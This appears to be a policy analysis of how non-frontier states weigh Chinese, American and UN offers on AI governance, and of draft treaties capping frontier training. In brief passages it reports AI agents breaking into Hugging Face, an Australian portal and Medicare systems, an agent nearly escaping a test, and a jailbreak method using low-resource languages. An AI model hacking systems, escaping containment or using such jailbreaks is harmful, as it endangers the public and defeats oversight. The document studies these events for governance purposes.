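WAICO does less to address the dangers of frontier AI. Hao and Liu don't describe any requirement that Chinese developers let other members test their models or inspect their training. China takes these dangers seriously in other settings, and Xi raised safety risks and human control with Trump in Shenzhen. But his government mainly offers the Global South training and technology. If this continues, the developing countries in WAICO could get useful help from a frontier state without much influence over what it builds.

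WAICO members' influence will depend partly on the voting rules, which Hao and Liu do not describe. If WAICO decides by consensus, any member, including China, can block a decision. If it decides by majority, 28 countries could in principle outvote their host, but weighted votes or a budget that comes mostly from Beijing would make that much less likely. A government that joined out of fear of domination should care about voting and funding as much as about the number of training places. The same concerns apply to any body that the United States or Europe might lead.

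WAICO also has few members for an organization meant to coordinate global governance. Its 29 signatories are about 15 per cent of the UN's members. Some 140 countries sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, and at least 111 of them did not sign the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Some may have needed more time or parliamentary approval. Others may be willing to support a Chinese text at the UN but reluctant to join a Chinese-led institution, because the United States would notice and the commitments would last longer.

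India is the most important Global South country outside the organization headquartered in Shanghai. The Tribune attributes India's decision not to join to the lasting distrust between India and China. India stayed out even though both countries speak of digital sovereignty and both voted for Russia's UN draft in November.

### What the United States offers

The United States has no equivalent of WAICO and wants no universal body. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. But he called AI only "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its bad elements carefully. Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. This request is a setback for Britain's plans for its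 G20 presidency.

Trump's position is not entirely consistent. On the day he spoke against global regulation, he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations for AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The remarks are compatible if he wants each country to regulate its own companies, or wants the two powers to agree on rules between themselves. Other governments would have no formal role in either case.

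The administration has chosen a voluntary arrangement for US companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on frontier AI, which no law compels the companies to follow. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

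The accord could still make other countries safer. If an auditor had found the weakness in OpenAI's safeguards before June, the company might have fixed it and prevented the Medicare breach. But an auditor who reports to an American company has no duty to tell the Australian or Kenyan government about a problem. The Jakarta Post's writer thinks the accord and the US–China talks together amount to a policy of "accelerate, audit and communicate, but do not constrain".

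Non-frontier governments launched the Paris Call six weeks after the accord. Of the six companies that signed the accord at the White House, only OpenAI and Anthropic were among the Paris Call's first signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had made safety promises to the US president but did not make them to France, Norway or Bahrain. These four may have disliked particular terms in the Paris text, such as the publication of test results. But the difference suggests that foreign governments have less influence than Washington over most of the six companies, even when they ask for something voluntary.

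The United States mainly offers other countries access to hardware. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among its first members. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Its founding declaration is not binding, and the partnership is not a form of AI oversight because it sets no safety rules for models. But it helps determine which countries the United States regards as reliable enough to have the best equipment.

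Pax Silica requires more of some members than of others. Japan makes materials and machines that American chip companies need, and could withhold them if Washington became unreasonable. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but buys its advanced chips from American firms. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An ally might accept this as protection, as it accepts an American military guarantee, but the protection will depend on decisions it has no vote in.

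US export rules can affect businesses in other countries. On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. According to Mint, the government also increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The change may well have a good security reason, since Chinese customers could otherwise avoid a chip ban by renting the same chips abroad. But a data centre owner in Southeast Asia could lose customers because of an American rule that no Southeast Asian government helped to write.

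The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does for frontier safety | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Warnings and possibly shared testing practice | Perhaps a lower risk of conflict |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Coordination of governance, with no checks on developers described | Training, technology and a seat for members |
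| White House accord | US government and six companies | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | Possibly safer models, but no formal role |
| Pax Silica | United States and selected partners | None directly | A more secure supply of hardware for members |

None of the four gives a non-frontier state the right to check a frontier laboratory. Great-power leadership currently protects these states less than the theory of great-power management would suggest, and the most valuable thing it offers them is access to chips.

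### Dealing with both sides

Few governments have to choose one power for everything. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) says both Washington and Beijing are seeking AI partners in Southeast Asia. A country sought by both can ask more of each. The Tribune article makes the same point about India, arguing that competition for markets limits how far the two powers can collude.

Singapore is perhaps the clearest example of a state that can use Chinese software and American hardware while asking for international oversight of both. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The next month Singapore joined Pax Silica. In September 2026 it signed the Call for Control, which neither frontier state did.

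India joined Pax Silica, an American supply partnership, but not WAICO, and then voted for the Russian UN draft, which the United States opposed. Qatar also belongs to Pax Silica and voted for the Russian draft. Evidently neither government thought that membership in Pax Silica obliged it to vote with the United States on AI.

Kazakhstan joined WAICO, China's organization, and was also one of the first states to sign the Call for Control. A state can easily do both, since WAICO offers training and the Call is a request for oversight. Indonesia also joined WAICO, although banks and public agencies in its region are preparing to use both American and Chinese systems.

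These choices are reasonable evidence that governments fear dependence on a single supplier. They are weaker evidence of how governments view oversight, because a country might use both Chinese models and American chips to get the best price. Most of the memberships also required little of governments, which can sign a declaration or join a new body without giving up much as long as nobody asks for an exclusive commitment.

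Hedging between the United States and China is harder when a country needs advanced chips. A country can download an open Chinese model and keep it even if its relations with Beijing later worsen, but the United States can refuse an export licence for chips or attach conditions to it. If the November rules lead Washington to ask which customers a foreign data centre serves, a government that wants American chips may have to turn away Chinese business. The small states with the least bargaining power would probably have to choose between the two first.

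### What the public thinks

Governments do not always share their citizens' opinions about the great powers. The best international evidence of those opinions comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. It covered about 28,000 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, along with a separate sample in the United States. China was not included, so every country surveyed except the United States is a non-frontier state.

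Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The figures below are medians across the countries surveyed.

| Regulator | Median share with at least some trust |
|---|---|
| Own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

In the typical country, well under half of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI, and the share who trusted China was ten points lower. The share who trusted the European Union was 16 points higher than for the United States, although the EU has no leading AI company. People may trust the EU more because it has passed a detailed AI law, or because they have less reason to fear it. Pew's choice of countries also raises the EU's score, because nine of the 25 are EU members, whose citizens were partly judging their own institutions.

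Trust in national governments to regulate AI effectively varied widely. In India 89 per cent of adults trusted their own country to do so, followed by 74 per cent in Indonesia and 72 per cent in Israel, but only 22 per cent did in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 per cent trusting their own country and 47 per cent not. Foreign governments that ask for outside checks on American laboratories might therefore find some sympathy among American voters, though the survey did not measure this.

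Indian public opinion closely matches the government's insistence on national control. An Indian government that handed AI regulation to a foreign-led body would find the decision hard to justify to the public. Indonesians also have high trust in their national government, so they were unlikely to be demanding a Chinese-led organization when it joined WAICO. The government probably joined for the practical benefits.

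The low trust in both frontier states is also consistent with the Call for Control and the Paris Call, whose founding governments sought a way to restrain developers that neither state would lead. It is less consistent with Pax Silica, whose members have tied part of their AI supply to the United States, but a government can buy American chips without trusting Washington to regulate AI.

Pew's question is a limited guide to views on frontier oversight. Pew asked about regulating the use of AI, and many respondents were probably thinking more of fake videos or their jobs than of training runs and capability thresholds. They also answered before the hacking incidents of 2026 and the start of the US–China dialogue. The sample includes India, Kenya and Nigeria, but no low-income country and none of the smaller states that joined WAICO. A survey on whether people want a UN agency, their own government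 or the two leading powers to inspect frontier laboratories would be much more useful to the diplomats now discussing oversight.

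## What do they ask for in return for their support?

Many governments bring requests to meetings where oversight of frontier AI is discussed, though few have said outright that their support depends on getting something in return. Anyone seeking their support for a treaty would have to answer some of these requests. The fullest list comes from the South Centre, a policy institute in Geneva that belongs to a group of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and says that talks on governing it are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice.

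The South Centre asked for control over national training data, money for infrastructure, partnerships for capacity-building, technology transfer, open-source AI, national rules that are compatible without being identical, and a role in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. As the list comes from an intergovernmental body, it is a fair guide to common concerns, but it does not commit any member government. The table combines the South Centre's requests most relevant to oversight with requests from individual governments and the UN.

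| Request | Who makes it | Likely effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A vote or an equal voice in the rules | South Centre, Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo, Pakistan | Could restrain them, if the rules cover development |
| Affordable computing power | South Centre, Barbados, African governments | Little, unless some of it goes to testing |
| Open models | South Centre | Less control over customers, but also over misuse |
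| Skills and technology transfer | South Centre, Bangladesh, Barbados | Little |
| Tests in local languages | India, UN Secretary-General | Could expose weak safeguards |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Australia, UN Secretary-General | Earlier disclosure |
| Payment for harm | Barbados, Paris Call signatories | Carelessness would cost more |
| A buyer's right to switch a system off | Barbados | Less damage from systems they have sold |

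### Computing power, open models and technology

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, more diverse data and training for workers, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. In the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, African governments planned regional data centres and a $60 billion fund of public, private and philanthropic money.

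These plans are mostly about using AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that most developing countries can benefit substantially without advancing the frontier, because adopting and adapting other people's models costs far less than building new ones. If the Bank is right, a limit on the largest training runs would do these countries little harm, provided they could still buy enough chips to run and adapt existing models. A limit on chip exports could hurt them much more.

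Adapting a model is easiest when its developer has published the weights. The South Centre wants open-source AI because open models let a country fit a system to its own languages and avoid dependence on one supplier. But the World Bank finds that the open share of new notable models has fallen steadily since 2020. A safety rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models could speed up that decline. Governments would find such a rule easier to accept if it came with guaranteed access to the restricted models on published terms, or if it applied to very few models.

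The South Centre wants technology transfer to be mandatory. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised a similar exchange, but the suppliers later decided for themselves what to sell. The United States is unlikely to accept a duty to share its most valuable technology while it is tightening its chip rules, and private companies own most of that technology.

Poorer countries ask for control over data, which gives them something to bargain with. The World Bank describes the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which lets people in Africa and other developing countries reuse a dataset if they share their changes on the same terms. Users elsewhere must also pay royalties or provide some other benefit. A licence like this could earn money for communities whose languages are scarce online, but it would not slow a frontier laboratory much, because the laboratory gets most of its training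 data elsewhere.

### Tests, warnings and the off switch

Requests for testing in local languages are partly about safety. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at a meeting in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI health assistant could miss an emergency. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform clearly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, Berliner Zeitung reports.

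Safeguards against deliberate misuse can also be weaker in these languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, and the model answered many that it refused in English. GPT-4 is now an old model and developers have had time to improve, but the experiment is a good reason for frontier laboratories to want testers from Kenya or India, since a criminal anywhere can use a translation tool.

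Guterres asked in Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Including near misses is useful. If OpenAI had told other governments about an agent that almost escaped from a test, they could have checked their own servers before anything happened to them.

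Mottley's demand that a laboratory pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank would be hard to enforce, as Nigeria's experience suggests. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws. The World Bank reports that Meta then said it might leave the country to avoid enforcement. Barbados has much less leverage than Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, and might need a treaty under which an American court would enforce a Barbadian judgment.

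Mottley also wants buyers to be able to switch a system off, but the supplier and its government currently have more power to do so. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to Mythos and Fable for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not tell its American users from the others, so it cut off everybody. Mottley's clause would not keep a useful system running after such an order. A buyer would need a notice period or a second supplier outside American jurisdiction to do that.

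### What civil-society groups want

Campaigners from the same countries share some of these requests but put more weight on limits. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, sent its views to the UN before the July meeting in Geneva. Its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, and on how to implement moratoria on systems with unacceptable risks. It also calls for someone to track any money for capacity-building.

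During the Geneva meeting, the alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum issued a joint statement. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* lists the statement's demands, which include public computing resources, accountability along the supply chain and an end to "AI extractivism", the use of poorer countries' labour, minerals and energy without a fair return. The groups also want to apply a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that contributed most to a problem, and are most able to act, do more. For frontier AI, this would put the heaviest obligations on the United States and China, the reverse of the nuclear treaty's arrangement.

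These groups don't necessarily speak for their governments. The alliance worries about harm by public bodies as well as companies, so some of its red lines would restrict the same governments that are asking for more computing power. For example, a ministry that wanted to use AI for surveillance would oppose the moratorium, even though it would welcome the money.

The campaigners' moratoria would not necessarily apply to frontier training either. In their submission, they ask the UN to move beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" towards harms that people already experience, such as the exploitation of data labellers. They contrast these with "hypothetical future risks". They wrote this in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and some of them might put it differently now.

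### The offers

The largest offer is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The UN's advisory body recommended a fund in 2024, and in February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. In his speech, he said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (Daily Tribune, 2026).

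Three billion dollars is about one per cent of private investment in American AI in 2025. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would give each about $22 million. Britain, by comparison, put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. A $22 million grant could still pay for a small team of testers for several years or a modest computing centre, but it would not make any country a frontier developer.

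The money has been slow to arrive. Nine months after Guterres named his $3 billion target, the closing statement from Bridgetown identified no donors and described the sum as a goal for initial pledges, according to Berliner Zeitung. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported that week that Guterres had "proposed" the fund. A government may have made a smaller or private promise, but a large public pledge would probably have been announced at a summit where the UN was asking for money.

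The UN has made more progress on its network of training and research centres. The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The number of centres is a poor measure of how useful they are for oversight, because a centre that teaches civil servants to use AI may employ nobody who can test a frontier model.

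Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and charities set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Xinhua reports that the aim is to give every country a basic level of computing power. Caribbean states, for example, could share one data centre that none of them would fill alone. Its staff could run and test open models, but could test closed models only through the access their developers allowed. The pool might also need American export licences for its chips, which would give Washington some influence over who used it.

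Help with ordinary computer security is further along. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill attributed his comparison of 500 incident response teams in rich countries with six in poor ones to the *World Development Report 2026*. The 500 cannot all be national teams, because there are fewer than 100 high-income countries. They probably include teams at companies and universities, so the gap between governments is smaller than 500 to six. World Bank experts quoted in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* say that 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team. There are about 25 low-income countries, so that would be about five teams, close to Gill's six.

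This gap is narrowing. The World Bank's *Trust by Design Securing Digital Development* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and an improved one in Rwanda. The ITU reports projects to build teams in six countries or territories, but only one, The Gambia, is low-income. Such teams are probably the cheapest help that would make a difference in a case like Australia's.

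### New Delhi sets the agenda

More than half a million people attended the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series that began at Bletchley to be held in the Global South, so it offers some evidence of what happens to frontier safety when a developing country sets the agenda. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to a South Centre policy brief by Narayanan and Danish (2026), compared with about 60 for the Paris statement a year earlier.

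"Secure and trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven themes. The others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and efficient infrastructure. Most of the accompanying documents are charters, guides and voluntary platforms. The document most closely related to safety, a framework for a Trusted AI Commons, would collect technical tools, tests and good practice for anyone to use.

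Frontier developers separately made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice by providing data that governments can draw on, and to strengthen the evaluation of models across languages and cultures. Abhishek Singh of India's national AI programme called the companies' agreement a "huge achievement". He pointed out that India has 22 official languages, while developers test most models largely in English.

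Neither of the New Delhi commitments deals with dangerous capabilities, loss of control or testing before release. Both are about how well the companies' products serve users, and the word "frontier" in the title refers to the companies that signed. They restrain developers less than the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to hold back models that they could not keep below them.

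It is not yet clear how much the companies have delivered. They are to report their progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which are voluntary, so a company that shared no data would face no penalty. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an American technology services company, complained more broadly at the summit that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

The summit produced the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched on 20 February. It plans five projects for its first year, including tests of models in several languages, guidelines for governments that buy AI, and an evaluation of health information systems. Urvashi Aneja, who founded one of the groups, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations could fill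 some of the gap because they see how people use AI locally. Such organisations cannot make developers cooperate, however. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras also warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

India's priorities were only part of the reason that frontier safety had a small place in New Delhi. The topic had already lost ground at the 2025 Paris summit, which a rich country hosted, and concern was lower in February than it became later in the year. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that close to 50 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2025, compared with 135 in 2026. When Barbados hosted its summit in November, after the summer's break-ins, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models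 under human control, according to Xinhua. So a host in the Global South can put frontier development on the agenda alongside requests for computing power and training, as Barbados did.

### Kenya's seat among the safety institutes

Unlike most developing countries, Kenya participates in the international network of AI safety institutes. It was a founding member in 2024, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told the New Delhi meeting that Kenya was the only member from the Global South. This is true only if one excludes Singapore, which is rich but belongs to the Group of 77.

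The network lets Kenya join specialists' discussions of how to test models, which are closer to the technical work than speeches in the General Assembly. In 2025 its members jointly tested the safeguards of language models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which they might well have left out if Kenya had not been a member.

But one seat cannot represent 54 African countries, let alone the Global South. Nor does it give Kenya a large institute like Britain's or agreements to examine some American models before release. Thigo said of influence in AI that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies." On that view, France and Japan are also outside the frontier, and Kenya has more in common with them than the usual division between rich and poor countries implies.

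### Does capacity-building support oversight or replace it?

People who favour capacity-building say that oversight needs it, because a government without its own evaluators may see a rich country's evaluators as gatekeepers. The South Centre asks for help to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems, skills that an inspecting agency would need its members to have. The World Bank found that 43 per cent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 per cent in high-income countries. Even under a good treaty, an underfunded regulator could do little with an incident report or a test result.

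Some proposals combine oversight of frontier models with support for poorer countries. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, suggested such a package for the Geneva meeting in January 2026. It included a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency, and a second framework for shared computing, regional centres and a voluntary trust fund. The package would give poorer countries a reason to support frontier testing and richer ones a reason to pay. Governments have not agreed to such an exchange, so it is unclear how many would accept it.

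Sceptics fear that access and training are pushing control of frontier AI off the agenda. Their best example is New Delhi, where the companies' promises left out dangerous capabilities. The South Centre's seven requests do not include inspecting frontier laboratories or limiting what they train. Even the UN's preparations for a summit on AI safety shifted towards access. Gill said he wanted a broader view because risks "do not arise only at the frontier", and gave one of the two roundtables to access, inclusion and languages. At that roundtable, the Emirati minister Noura Al Kaabi spoke about cultural heritage and her country's Falcon models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

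Companies may also prefer this agenda. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South, dpa-AFX reports. Both statements may be right, but only the second would bring Microsoft new customers. Companies and frontier states can offer training places and cheap access at little cost, and a government grateful for them may be slower to ask for inspections.

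However, the evidence that capacity-building has caused the neglect of frontier control is weak. The United States rejects global governance of AI whatever the Global South asks for, and China offers training through its own organisation without promising to open its laboratories. Probably neither position would have changed if developing countries had dropped every request for computing power. Kenya and South Africa, which both want a larger share in AI, were also among the first 20 states to sign the Call for Control.

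Help that pays for testers and incident teams could restrain a frontier developer, but help that pays for chips for a farming service would not. The four purposes Guterres gave for his fund in February did not include testing. By November, Radio Generation was describing the fund as support for the skills, resources and institutions that countries need to oversee AI. If the fund reached its target and spent a fifth of it on evaluators and incident teams, each member of the Group of 77 would get about $4.5 million. That would be enough to hire people who could judge a test result, but they would still need a developer's permission, or a treaty, to examine a model before its release.

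## Would they back binding limits on frontier development, and could they bring them about?

A government with good evaluators could learn what a new model can do, but could not stop a foreign company from training a more dangerous one. Some researchers want a treaty that would stop such training, to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) until someone knows how to build it safely.

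Two draft treaties that would set binding limits on frontier development give non-frontier states very different roles. In one, the United States and China lead and all other states join them. In the other, middle powers start alone and press the United States and China to follow. Researchers and campaigners wrote both, so the drafts show what an agreement might contain but not what any government wants.

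### How far governments have gone

The international texts of autumn 2026 would not cap training. Under the Call for Control, states would meet if a model crossed one of the capability thresholds, but its developer would not have to stop. Nor would the developer have to stop under the Paris Call or the framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown. A government's support for any of these texts is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a cap. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it allows developers to train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, subject to extra duties.

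In the September speeches, Pakistan's foreign minister came closest to calling for a slowdown. He said that people must limit the speed of future capabilities, but he wanted every state to share in the decision. Judging by their speeches, India and Argentina would probably resist a cap.

### A cap that Washington and Beijing would run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published the more detailed draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with notes on precedents. Its central rule depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

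| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A university in Nairobi or Helsinki could therefore train small models freely. Any larger group of chips would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

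The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's and below the current frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as this threshold allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Members could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

A cap on computation alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²³ operations would, in about two years, produce a model as able as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans or controls research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Applied research, for example on drugs or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

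Each member would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared sites and register them. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips, aided by cameras and measurements of electricity use. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors with a credible suspicion could demand entry to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

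Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some debates by invitation, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. The council would also have to approve every surprise inspection, so either power could block one on its own territory. Both would still use their intelligence agencies to watch each other, and the treaty's technical staff would have to give them all the information the staff collected. States outside the council, such as Norway and Kenya, would have no equal right to that information. Scher and colleagues say the council follows the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, none of which has a veto.

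Penalties would start with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility, even in a country that never joined, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Because the council would decide by consensus, Washington or Beijing could presumably block a finding against itself.

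A state could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only after removing or disabling its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea would have to give up much of its chip industry to withdraw.

Some states would give up much more than others by joining. Kenya would lose little that it has now. It could run existing models and buy chips from other members with a presumption of approval, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. France would lose the chance of a frontier model from Mistral. The Netherlands would probably lose most, because the research limits would cover much of ASML's work on better machines, and the United States and China would both have to agree to each sale of AI chip-making equipment, even to another member.

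In return, every member would get a real limit on the laboratories in California and Hangzhou, which none of the existing initiatives offers. This matches great-power rule in the earlier worked example, with a large cut in risk and a large loss of autonomy. A government should accept it only if it thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely.

### Why the two powers might agree

Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt frontier development. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" suggests that this was still true of the United States in November 2026.

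*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to change the minds of people who want America to race to build superintelligence. They usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. If so, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was complete. A system that could overpower a rival's forces might also overpower its owner, if the owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, the system would concentrate so much power in a few hands that American democracy might not survive.

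On these assumptions, each power would do best if neither built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and a treaty with reliable inspection may be enough to solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would also have to punish violations, because each side gains by racing even when the other stops.

The argument can persuade only leaders who accept its assumptions. A president who expects AI to bring steady commercial and military gains has no such reason to stop.

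MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route in which the two powers first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but nobody has announced an arrangement for notification of training runs.

Other states would matter even in a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a joint halt by the two powers without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. That should give France or South Korea some influence over the terms. But they also expect sanctions to bring in countries that the treaty's benefits do not attract, so the two powers might not need to bargain much.

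### A coalition that would start without them

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, drafted the agreement for middle powers. Their reasoning builds on *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which assumes that access to AI will outweigh every other source of national power. On this view, once AI does most of the research needed to improve AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power's only option would then be to ally with a superpower and hope for mercy afterwards, a choice the organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". An alliance would not help if superintelligence escaped human control. They conclude that middle powers should try to stop everyone, including their own allies, from building it.

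Their draft is meant to work with a system of checks like MIRI's, and it adds ways to press other states to accept that system. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, though many international lawyers would dispute that claim.

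The members would agree in advance how to respond to each type of breach, and would act together. They would then have less to argue about in a crisis, and the target would find it harder to single out one country. Someone would still have to decide whether a secret training run had crossed a line. Australia did not notice a foreign AI agent inside its own server, and most members would find it much harder to detect a hidden project in another country.

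The duties would begin only when the members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people. On 2025 figures, the first 20 states to sign the Call for Control have roughly 15 per cent of output and 6 per cent of people. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the economic condition, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Because rich democracies could not start the agreement alone, the Global South would have more bargaining power than it has in most AI initiatives.

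A member would risk little before that point, but afterwards it would lose sales to the United States and China. It might also have to do without ChatGPT, Claude and Chinese services as long as those countries did not join.

| | MIRI draft | Middle-power draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | United States and China | A coalition with 20% of world output and people |
| Main duties | Cap on training, limits on research, monitored chips | Similar checks, plus trade restrictions on outsiders |
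| Verification | Registers, inspectors, American and Chinese intelligence | A system like MIRI's for states that accept it |
| Decisions | Two powers, each with a veto | Joint responses, agreed in advance |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Export controls, sanctions and isolation; force in extreme cases |
| What a non-frontier member gives up | Frontier training, and control over chip exports | The same, plus much trade with the frontier states |
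| What it keeps | Existing models, small-scale training and applied research | Much the same, but perhaps not foreign AI services |
| What it gains | A halt that the two powers enforce | A larger say, and a halt if the pressure works |

### What the coalition could withhold

The middle-power draft depends on leverage. Its possible sources differ greatly in speed and strength, and the estimates below are rough.

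| Source | Main holders | How fast it would bite | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Months if servicing stopped; a year or more for new machines | Withhold American parts and machines |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Months for new data centres; little effect on existing ones | Threaten defence ties |
| Minerals | DR Congo, South Africa | Months or longer | Stockpiles, other suppliers, separate deals |
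| Markets | EU, India, Japan, Britain | Quickly, through lost sales | Tariffs, or cutting off AI services |
| Talent | Europe, Canada, India and others | Years | Higher pay and easier visas |
| Data-centre sites | United Arab Emirates, Nordic states | At once, at those sites | Move work home; stop supplying chips |

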